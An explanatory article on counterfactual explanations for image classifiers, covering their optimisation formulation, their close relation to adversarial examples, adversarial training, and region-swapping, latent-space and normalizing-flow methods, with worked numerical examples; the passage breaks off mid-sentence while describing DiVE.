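# Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers: how they are made, what they show and what they leave unexplained

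## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classification is

A counterfactual explanation of an image classification is an altered version of the image, close to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class. The altered image is usually just called a counterfactual. Researchers make counterfactuals to find out what a classifier responds to. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) phrase the question as "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?" A flip is a change in the predicted class caused by an edit.

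If a classifier labels a portrait "smiling", the portrait's counterfactual is the nearest version of it that the same classifier labels "not smiling". If the classifier works as its designers hoped, the two pictures show the same person with the same hair in the same light, and differ around the mouth. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for such counterfactuals using CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. They flipped the class in 99.9% of attempts, with edits concentrated around the mouth. A viewer who compares an original with its counterfactual can conclude that the altered features mattered to this classification. It is harder to say how much more the viewer can conclude, and that depends on how the counterfactual was made.

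### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Zeng and colleagues used for CelebA-HQ, has three values per pixel, or 196,608 in all. The classifier, typically a neural network, passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one number for each class. This number is the class's score, or logit, and the class with the highest score wins. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

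$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A portrait that scores 2.0 for "smiling" and 0.5 for "not smiling" thus gets probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18.

Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a space with 196,608 dimensions, one for each number in the image. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where its choice changes from one class to another. With two classes, the scores are equal there and each probability is 0.5. An edit that flips the class moves the image across the boundary. High accuracy does not determine where the boundary lies. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) compared classifiers that used the same input features and differed only in the final stage, and found that their counterfactual behaviour could vary substantially even though their accuracy was similar.

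Most of the space contains nothing a person would recognise. An image whose 196,608 numbers are chosen at random looks like television static. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space, and researchers call this part the data manifold. Some directions from a realistic portrait lead to other realistic portraits (the head turns a little, the light dims), but most lead to noise.

### The optimisation problem

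With these pieces in place, the search for a counterfactual has a compact statement. Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for a candidate, $c(x')$ for the class the classifier gives it, $t$ for the target class and $\mathcal{M}$ for the data manifold. The problem is then

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') = t \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two images are. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give essentially this formulation for two classes.

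Dropping each part in turn shows what it contributes. Without the class condition, the best answer is the original image, at distance zero. If distance didn't count, any image of the target class would do, including a photograph of a different person who isn't smiling. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts this as a counterfactual in principle and treats closeness as the measure of its quality. But two unrelated portraits differ in thousands of ways, so comparing them would not show which features matter. Without the manifold condition, the search tends to return an adversarial example, an image with a faint, meaningless disturbance that changes the class.

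The formula leaves three things open.

One choice is how to measure the distance between the original image and the counterfactual. Adding up the differences between pixels is easy but matches human judgement poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value, though a viewer sees the same picture. According to lecture slides on *Counterfactual Explanations* from the course Interpretable Machine Learning, a sum of absolute differences can be reasonable for tables of data but not for images. Even with a good distance, the smallest change may not be the best explanation. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face that already sits on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the classification may be a faint combination of unrelated pixels, and they would prefer a clear change to one feature, such as the mouth, even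 if it is larger.

Someone also has to choose the target class. A smile classifier has only one alternative class, but a bird species classifier has many, and the edit that turns one species into a close relative will differ from the edit that turns it into a gull.

The edited image should also be realistic. Nobody has a formula for the set of realistic images, so most current methods approximate it with a generative model, which is trained to produce such images. The explanation then depends on a second model with its own biases, so an edit may reflect the generative model rather than the classifier.

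Searching for the "nearest" counterfactual also involves a smaller choice, which is when to stop. A stopping rule is needed because the scores tie on the boundary itself, and from any point beyond it one can usually move a little closer. Zeng and colleagues stop once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. With two classes, that means a score about 1.7 higher than the other class's, so their counterfactuals lie some way past the boundary.

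### From loan applicants to pictures

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people, before the idea was applied to images. In the paper's example, a lender turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This explanation can help the applicant understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and the lender need not disclose how the software works. The paper takes the notion of a "closest possible world" from the philosopher David Lewis's work on counterfactuals, and uses it to mean that the useful alternative is the one that changes as little as possible.

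European law has since come close to this form of explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation, but that handing over a complex formula would not be.

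To find the closest world, Wachter and colleagues solved

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's output and $y'$ the output they wanted. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving away from the original. In practice they solved for $x'$ and raised the weight $\lambda$ repeatedly until the output came close enough to $y'$. For $d$ they suggested adding up the absolute change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. A sum of this kind tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

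Their experiments show how much a counterfactual depends on the way distance is measured. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, was predicted to do slightly better than average. Under plain squared distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0. The network was the same both times, so the change in distance alone altered how important grades and exam scores appeared to be.

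The same experiments also produced unrealistic counterfactuals, because the formula has no manifold condition. The search assigned fractional and negative values to race, which the dataset records as 0 or 1, and proposed a grade average of −1.6 for another student. Such faults are easy to spot in tabular data, and some are easy to repair. For race, the researchers restricted the values to 0 or 1 and ran the search again.

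This kind of repair can't be done by hand for images. A reader knows what it means for income to rise in a loan table, but a pixel has only a position and a colour, so the reader learns nothing from being told that the red value in row 112, column 87 should rise by three. There is also no simple rule that separates realistic combinations of pixels from unrealistic ones. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues attribute the difficulty of moving from tables to images to these uninterpretable features, and they see generative models as a promising solution. Wachter and colleagues had already written that a counterfactual must come from a *possible* world as well as a close one, and that more research was needed before anyone could rely on the method for images.

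An early way to make realistic changes was to copy parts of real photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues took a second image that the system already placed in the target class and searched it for regions to copy into the original. Later work used generative models. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines the goal as the smallest *semantically meaningful* change, meaning one that a person can understand.

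### How a counterfactual differs from a saliency map

The more familiar way to explain an image classification is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image that marks the pixels to which the classifier's score is most sensitive. The basic version takes the derivative of the score $s_k$ with respect to each pixel and ignores the sign:

$$A = \left|\nabla_x\, s_k(x)\right|$$

A large value at a pixel means that a tiny change there would move the score a lot. For the smiling portrait, the map might highlight the mouth without showing whether the corners should drop, the teeth disappear or the lips change colour. Other heatmap methods keep the sign, so they can mark a region as counting for or against a class, but they don't show what would have to replace it. A counterfactual shows the replacement, and it can also show changes that have no particular location, such as a shift in colour or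 image quality.

The difference matters most when the classification depends on something being absent. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* discusses scans in which a classifier has found no tumour. An explanation that works by locating the tumour has little to highlight in these scans, and an altered version that the classifier does label as a tumour is more informative.

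A basic saliency map needs little computation, just one backward pass through the network, while a counterfactual requires a search that can stall or fail. The two methods can also be combined, as when Zeng and colleagues use a saliency map at each step to decide which part of the face to edit.

### Shortcuts

Counterfactuals are especially useful when a classifier has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately created a shortcut by adding a watermark to the corner of every portrait in CelebA, a large set of celebrity faces. They made the watermark bolder in most of the smiling portraits and fainter in most of the others. A classifier trained on these pictures learned to use the watermark.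 Ordinary accuracy figures can miss shortcuts because the test pictures often contain the same coincidence as the training pictures.

A counterfactual can expose a classifier's reliance on a planted watermark. Delzer and Bender show two portraits altered so that the classifier's output changes from "not smiling" to "smiling". In one, the mouth smiles. In the other, the mouth is unchanged and the watermark is more opaque. They call the second a "false" counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling, but it is the more valuable of the two as evidence about the classifier. A counterfactual shows how the classifier responds to a face, which may not match what is true of the face. This mismatch can also occur without a planted watermark. When Bender and colleagues searched for ways to turn "smiling" into "not smiling" on ordinary CelebA portraits, one of the edits outlined the face in black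 and left the smile unchanged.

### One prediction, the whole rule and the workings inside

The watermark picture is a local explanation because it explains a single prediction, the one for that portrait. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves across its inputs. Delzer and Bender's heatmaps show that the bold watermark sometimes led the classifier to ignore the mouth completely, while in another portrait the mouth contributed as it should. Someone who saw only one of these cases would get the wrong idea of the classifier as a whole.

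A classifier's "global decision mechanism" can mean either its decision rule, which is the whole mapping from image features to classes, or its internal computation, which is the steps the network takes to carry out that rule. Two networks can have the same decision rule but compute it differently. Suppose the rule is to label an image "smiling" whenever the mouth turns up or the watermark is bold. One network could detect each feature separately and label the image "smiling" if it finds at least one. Another could check for a flat mouth and a faint watermark, and label the image "smiling" unless it finds both. The two networks would give every image the same label.

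*Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online guide to interpretability, similarly separates methods that examine only how a model's output changes with its input from those that analyse the model's parts. It places counterfactual explanations in the first group. Wachter and colleagues presented it as an advantage that their explanations describe how a decision depends on external facts without describing the model's internal logic. Many image methods do use the network's internals, because its derivatives guide their search. But the finished counterfactual is still a pair of images with two different classes, and both of the imaginary smile networks would classify that pair in the same way.

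## Why a plain search over pixels produces adversarial examples

The simplest way to search for a counterfactual is to adjust the pixel values directly. A program runs the classifier on the original image to get the class scores, then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which lists how fast the target class's score would rise as each pixel value rose. The program moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the target score, with a slight pull back towards the original image, and repeats this until the predicted class changes.

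*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes how this search works much like training a network, except that it holds the network fixed and adjusts the image. The gradient ranks possible changes only by how much they move the score, and nothing in the search refers to mouths or teeth.

With an ordinary classifier, the search succeeds quickly, but the result shows a viewer almost nothing. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives an example in which the classifier became highly confident in the chosen class almost at once, although the image had gained only fine-grained noise and no features of that class.

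### A worked example

The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and that a positive score means "smiling" and a negative one "not smiling". Suppose also that a portrait scores 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for "smiling".

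The gradient of this score is simply the list of weights. To lower the score, the search reduces each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness per value, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255. If every value moves by that amount, the score falls by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59$$

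The portrait now scores −0.09 and the classifier labels it "not smiling". Nobody looking at the two pictures would notice a difference of one brightness level.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an image has $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, a step of size $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. How visible the change is depends on $\epsilon$, but the shift in the score also grows with $n$. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has only 784 values, so the same step with weights of the same size would shift its score by 0.003.

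Random noise of equal strength is harmless because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, the score typically shifts by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less than under the adversarial change. All 150,528 small steps in the adversarial change push the score in the same direction, even though the change looks like noise.

Asking for the smallest change makes the problem worse. The search has to lower the portrait's score by 0.5 points. It could push 500 values from one end of their range to the other, which would leave visible specks, or move all 150,528 values by 0.0033 each, which would be invisible. Under ordinary Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), the image with specks is 22.4 from the original and the other only 1.3, so the search selects the invisible change. Two photographs of this size from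 ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Measuring distance by the sum of absolute changes doesn't help here, because the total is 500 in both cases.

Real image classifiers are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. To test this, they took a single step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. Shifting each pixel value by 0.007, too little to see, changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified a photograph.

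Later researchers disputed this account of the cause. One rival explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that the noise contains patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs, though people don't notice them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes their most striking evidence, a new network trained only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the class that the noise had made a classifier choose. A bird altered to pass for a bicycle, for example, would be labelled "bicycle". The network still did well on unaltered photographs.

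### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

The altered portrait is very close to the original and falls in a different class, as a counterfactual should, but it is also a typical adversarial example. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, since both come from finding the smallest change to an input that changes its class. They were puzzled that the same procedure could seem to explain a loan decision yet make an image classifier look inexplicable.

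Wachter and colleagues had suggested two ways to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, and Browne and Swift reject both. The first was that work on adversarial examples used the wrong distance, one that favours tiny changes to many values over larger changes to a few. But other researchers had already fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is a sparse and visible change that still explains nothing. The second was that adversarial images don't come from a "possible world". Browne and Swift answer that people live among manipulated images, and that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

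Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically the same. One proposed explanation for the difference between them is what the inputs mean to people, since income means something to a loan applicant and a single pixel value doesn't.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two can't be the same kind of thing. He imagines a perfect classifier that always gives the correct label. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since a 3 can be redrawn until it becomes a 9 and the classifier will correctly call it a 9.

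He draws two distinctions from this. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Requiring the closest possible counterfactual keeps irrelevant changes out of an explanation. Suppose a rejected loan applicant sees an alternative application that differs in both salary and gender, though the salary alone would have changed the decision. She would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her.

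By these definitions, the altered portrait is an adversarial example, because the person is still smiling and the classifier gets it wrong. It is also a counterfactual if the search has found the smallest possible change. The watermark portrait that Delzer and Bender produced was misclassified too, since the face wasn't smiling, yet it showed exactly what the classifier had learned. Misclassification therefore can't be the reason the altered portrait fails as an explanation. Freiesleben's definitions allow a counterfactual to fail in this way, because a counterfactual *explanation* must also present the counterfactual in a way that a person can understand.

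The algorithms are harder to tell apart than the concepts. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the search proposed by Wachter and colleagues with two standard attacks, one of which is DeepFool. For a linear score, Euclidean distance and a target score of zero (the decision boundary), the two methods change the image by

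$$\delta_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w\rVert^2}\,w \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on staying close to the original. (Wachter and colleagues put the weight on the other term, so raising theirs corresponds to lowering this one.) As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the two changes become identical. For the smiling portrait, both methods then move every value by 0.0033, about 0.85 of a brightness level. Saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds this up to one full level, which gives the altered portrait from the worked example.

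When $\lambda$ is larger, the counterfactual search stops a little short of the boundary, so the outputs differ. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two portraits would be about 0.08 apart, which is small compared with the total change of 1.3. Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper limits on such gaps for models that are approximately linear around the original input. The limits depend on $\lambda$, the size of the gradient and how far the original score is from the target.

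They checked these limits on three datasets about income, bail and credit, and found no violations. They also ranked the input features by how much each method changed them. For small neural networks on the income and bail data, the rankings from the counterfactual search and the two attacks had average correlations between 0.92 and 0.97. These experiments used tabular data, so they don't measure how similar the methods' results are on photographs, but they do show that a search meant to explain a classifier can return results similar to those of an attack.

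### What the noise fails to explain

The altered portrait gives accurate information about the classifier. It shows that the decision boundary passes within one brightness level of the original image, and that many tiny contributions can add up to a different classification. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it may even contain patterns that the classifier relies on for ordinary photographs. But a viewer who wants to know why the classifier labeled this portrait "smiling" can't name anything that changed, or say what to look for in the next portrait.

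An adversarial change can still be hard to interpret when it is visible. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) departs from Freiesleben by treating imperceptibility as the mark of an adversarial example. But Goodfellow and colleagues produced a visible change that was hard to interpret. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%. The best attack on such a simple model is known exactly, so they could print it as a picture. They remarked that a person would not readily recognise it as having anything to do with 3s and 7s.

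Browne and Swift's account fits these cases best, because a watermark, unlike a pattern of weight signs, means something to the viewer. But they go too far in saying that changes to individual pixels can't uncover the factors people care about. With a different classifier, the same search over the same pixels can produce a recognisable object.

### Explaining a classifier that resists the noise

That different classifier is the product of adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small disturbances. At each step of training, a program attacks the current network by looking for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of each training image. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the attacked images still get their original labels:

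$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $L$ measures the error and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. A classifier whose score depends on 150,528 tiny weights does badly in this training, because the attack can use all of them at once.

Once small disturbances no longer change the classifier's decision, the search has to make larger changes, which tend to be recognisable. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that raising a class score on a standard network generally gives a grainy copy of the original, whereas on an adversarially trained network it gives an image that resembles the target class. They found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by basing each decision on many noisy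 copies of the image. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) used the effect to generate and edit pictures with only a classifier.

People respond to these changes as well. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs to change the decisions of adversarially trained classifiers, then showed the results to people for up to 0.8 seconds. Alterations at distances of up to 30 from the original also changed what people said they saw, while random changes at a distance of 30 did not.

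Researchers don't fully understand the link between robustness and readable gradients. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites a case in which training against a weak attack gave a network little or no protection but still produced gradients that looked meaningful to people. A readable counterfactual therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

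With this repair, unlike with later methods, no second model influences the picture, which is why *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) works directly on pixels. On a robust ImageNet classifier, measuring the changes by Euclidean distance spread them into the background, and measuring them by the sum of absolute changes gave single pixels unnatural colours. The paper therefore uses a measure between the two. Even so, 18 machine learning researchers in a study judged only 38% of the resulting images realistic and 63% to contain meaningful features of the target class.

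Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Augustin and colleagues' ordinary network classified 96.2% of the test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could move each image by a distance of 0.5. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 70.4% but lowered accuracy on the original images to 90.8%. Their variant, which also trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated images, recovered part of the loss, with 93.5% on the original images and 70.5% under attack.

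The lower accuracy may reflect a deeper problem, that the robust classifier uses different features from the ordinary one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen in a small mathematical model. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean 0.04 towards the correct label and a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that ignores the strong feature and averages the weak ones is more than 99% accurate. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong label reverses the sign of these means and brings the accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without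 the attack.

A counterfactual for the robust classifier in this model would change the strong feature. The ordinary classifier gives that feature no weight, so the same edit would not change its score. The counterfactual would therefore be easy to read but would explain the ordinary classifier incorrectly.

Something similar may happen with real images. Using their robust classifier, Boreiko and colleagues found that edits towards "granny smith", a variety of apple, added watermark text, a shortcut they traced to the training pictures. They reported that their findings carried over to other ImageNet classifiers. But *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which could also explain non-robust classifiers, found no such text in the edits for two of them, Swin and ConvNeXt, though both showed shortcuts similar to the robust one's for "white shark" and "tench". The comparison is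 imperfect because Swin and ConvNeXt had also trained on a larger set of pictures, which might have weakened the apple shortcut. Still, anyone who had used the robust network to explain Swin or ConvNeXt would have reported a dependence on text that those networks' own counterfactuals didn't show.

Adversarial training is a sound fix when the robust classifier is the one people will use. To explain an ordinary classifier already in use, researchers have to leave it unchanged and restrict the edits to the image instead, usually with a generative model. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) does this with what is essentially an adversarial attack that edits a generative model's internal representation of the image, from which the model then generates the pixels.

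## Editing images through regions and latent spaces

Two older methods limit the search to edits a person can recognise. Both predate diffusion models and are still used. One copies regions from a real photograph, and the other searches among the images a generative model can produce.

### Copying regions from a second photograph

To change a classification, Goyal and colleagues copy as few regions as they can from a second image, one of the target class, into the original. The copying takes place inside the network. Partway through its layers, a typical image classifier represents the picture as a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch. The network that Goyal and colleagues trained to recognise 200 bird species had a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 512 numbers in each. If $F$ is the original's feature map and $F'$ the second image's, the edited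 map is

$$F^* = (1-a)\circ F + a\circ PF'$$

where $a$ has a 1 for every cell to be replaced and a 0 for every other cell, $\circ$ multiplies each cell by its entry in $a$, and $P$ rearranges the second grid so that any of its cells can go anywhere in the first. The remaining layers then compute the class scores from $F^*$. The best explanation is the one with the fewest 1s in $a$.

There are too many combinations of swaps to test, so the search makes one swap at a time. Two grids of 49 cells allow 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps. A program tries them all, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the target class, and repeats until the class changes. This doesn't guarantee the smallest set of swaps. For the birds, it took 7.4 swaps on average (about 15% of the grid) when the target species was chosen at random, and 5.3 when the target was a similar species. A faster version based on gradients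 found the same solution as the full search in about 80% of cases.

The swaps can help explain mistakes. The network classified one red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on its wing was hard to see. When Goyal and colleagues asked what would produce the correct class, the search copied in a red spot from another blackbird.

The method depends on having a suitable second image. When Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same target species, the search picked the same cell of the original as most important 78% of the time, so the choice of photograph usually mattered little. But the search can copy only what is visible of the second bird in its particular pose. In one failure, the second bird's long legs replaced the original bird's head. The swapped regions lay near the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. Vandenhende et al.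 (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore looked for semantically consistent swaps, in which a head replaces a head.

The viewer also sees something different from what the network classified. Goyal and colleagues changed the class by editing the feature map, but for display they pasted the matching patches together as pixels. The network might classify the pasted picture differently, and there may be no image that produces the edited map.

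SEDC, another region-based method, removes segments of the original image, so it needs no second image. *XposedMIA* (2026) studies how explanations can help an attacker find out whether an image was in a classifier's training data. It uses both SEDC and DiVE, a latent-space method.

### Moving in a latent space

A generative model removes the need for a second photograph. Its generator $g$ turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent coordinates, into an image $x = g(z)$. The latent space is the set of all such lists. To make a counterfactual, a program finds a $z$ that reproduces the original image, then adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels until the classifier assigns $g(z)$ to the target class.

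A short derivation shows why this suppresses noise. Let $s(x)$ be the target class's score and $\nabla s$ its gradient with respect to the pixel values. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table with one row per pixel value and one column per latent coordinate. Each column lists how the image changes when that coordinate rises slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to $z$ is $J^T\nabla s$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

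$$z' = z + \eta\, J^T \nabla s$$

For a small step, the generated image changes by about $J(z'-z)$, and therefore

$$x' \approx x + \eta\, J J^T\, \nabla s$$

A search over pixels would have added $\eta\,\nabla s$. The only difference is the factor $JJ^T$.

Take an image of just two pixels, and suppose that in realistic images the two are nearly always equally bright. A generator for such images might be $g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1 + 0.1z_2,\; z_1 - 0.1z_2)$. The first coordinate brightens both pixels together, and the second slightly brightens one while dimming the other. Then

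$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ 1 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad JJ^T = \begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}$$

If the classifier's gradient is $(1, 1)$, the image moves by $\eta\,(2, 2)$. If the gradient is $(1, -1)$, which would make the pixels unequal, the image moves by $\eta\,(0.02, -0.02)$, a hundred times less, and without the coordinate $z_2$ it would not move at all.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real image. A generator with 512 latent coordinates can change a portrait of 150,528 values in at most 512 independent directions at any point. The factor $JJ^T$ removes all components outside those directions, which contain only about 0.3% of the squared length of a random noise pattern.

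But $JJ^T$ also reweights the directions it keeps. In the two-pixel example, a step in $z_1$ changes the image ten times as much as an equal step in $z_2$, and this factor of ten applies twice, once through $J^T$ and once through $J$. A latent search therefore favours features that the generator varies easily, even when the classifier's score is more sensitive to other features. As a result, two generators can produce different counterfactuals for the same classifier and portrait.

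### Diffeomorphic counterfactuals

In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) gave this argument its standard form. They treat the generator as a change of coordinates, much as an astronomer simplifies the planets' paths by measuring them from the sun instead of the earth. They prefer to use a normalizing flow, a network whose layers can all be run backwards, so that every image has exactly one latent point and no information is lost in finding it. The method is named after diffeomorphisms, which are smooth maps with smooth inverses.

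A flow has as many latent coordinates as the image has pixel values, so its $JJ^T$ removes no direction completely. Training makes it shrink the directions that lead away from realistic images. Dombrowski and colleagues assume that these images fill a thin layer around a surface of much lower dimension. The flow's latent points follow a bell curve with a spread of about one in every direction, and a well-trained flow sends nearly all of them into the layer, so an ordinary step in latent space can produce only a tiny step across it. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, if the flow matches the data distribution closely enough, the part of $JJ^T$ that points away from the surface shrinks to zero as the layer gets thinner.

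They checked this on data whose manifold they knew exactly, a helix in three-dimensional space. One class lay on the upper half and the other on the lower half. In 1,000 successful searches, ordinary gradient steps ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, while latent steps ended at 0.01.

The latent search turned a handwritten 4 into a 9 by closing the gap at the top, without changing the slant or thickness of the strokes. For the class "blond", it mostly changed the hair. For a classifier of chest X-rays, it brightened the centre of the picture so that the heart looked enlarged. Separately trained simple classifiers also assigned the new class to these images much more often than they did to adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the edits add real features of the target class, but weaker evidence that the original classifier relies on those features.

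The method does not explicitly penalise distance from the original image. It starts at that image and stops when the target class reaches the required probability, which was 0.99 in most of the experiments. An earlier method by Joshi and colleagues penalised differences between the two images. When Dombrowski and colleagues strengthened that penalty, the counterfactuals stayed closer to the originals, but the separately trained classifier assigned them to the target class less often.

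Flows need a lot of memory because every layer holds as many numbers as the image, which is more than three million for a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. For large images, Dombrowski and colleagues switched to two smaller kinds of generative model. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into latent coordinates and a generator that rebuilds the image from them. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

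An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so a program must search for a latent point whose image resembles the original, and the match may be poor. In one of Dombrowski and colleagues' examples, the GAN reproduced a person's arm poorly before any counterfactual edit was made. They therefore measured the edits from the reconstructed portrait rather than the photograph. Their proof for autoencoders and GANs also needs the stronger assumption that the generator can produce every image on the data manifold.

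More recent work on flows includes flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise smoothly into realistic images. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use it to make counterfactuals.

### When the classifier itself can be inverted

The formula with $JJ^T$ is an approximation for small steps. An exact formula exists if the classifier is an invertible network followed by one linear layer. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, built such a classifier to test whether counterfactuals help people find biases. The network $\varphi$ turns an image into features $z = \varphi(x)$, and the last layer computes the score

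$$f(x) = w^Tz + b$$

Adding $\alpha w$ to the features gives a new score of

$$w^T(z + \alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\, w^Tw$$

so the score changes by exactly $\alpha\, w^Tw$, however large the step. Running the network backwards then gives the image:

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

Setting $\alpha = -f(x)/w^Tw$ reaches the decision boundary, where the score is zero. If a portrait scores 0.5 and $w^Tw$ is 0.25, $\alpha$ is −2. The DeepFool attack takes the same step for a linear classifier, but it applies the step to pixels and gets noise, while here it applies to features that the network has learned.

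The method needs no search, and no second model influences the picture. The formula guarantees the score but not that the new features correspond to a realistic image, so Sixt and colleagues trained the network on an unsupervised objective as well as on the classification task. Their invertible classifier was 96.7% accurate on synthetic pictures of two block-shaped animals. But the method can't explain most classifiers already in use, because they aren't invertible.

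### Choosing what the latent coordinates control

For an ordinary classifier, the usefulness of a latent search depends on what each latent coordinate represents. If one coordinate changes the hair, age and lighting together, the counterfactual will change all three, and the viewer won't know which affected the classifier's output.

DiVE, which Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, uses an autoencoder trained to keep its coordinates disentangled, so that each ideally controls one recognisable property. It also looks for several counterfactuals at once. If $\delta_i$ is the $i$-th change to the latent coordinates and $x_i$ the resulting image, the program minimises

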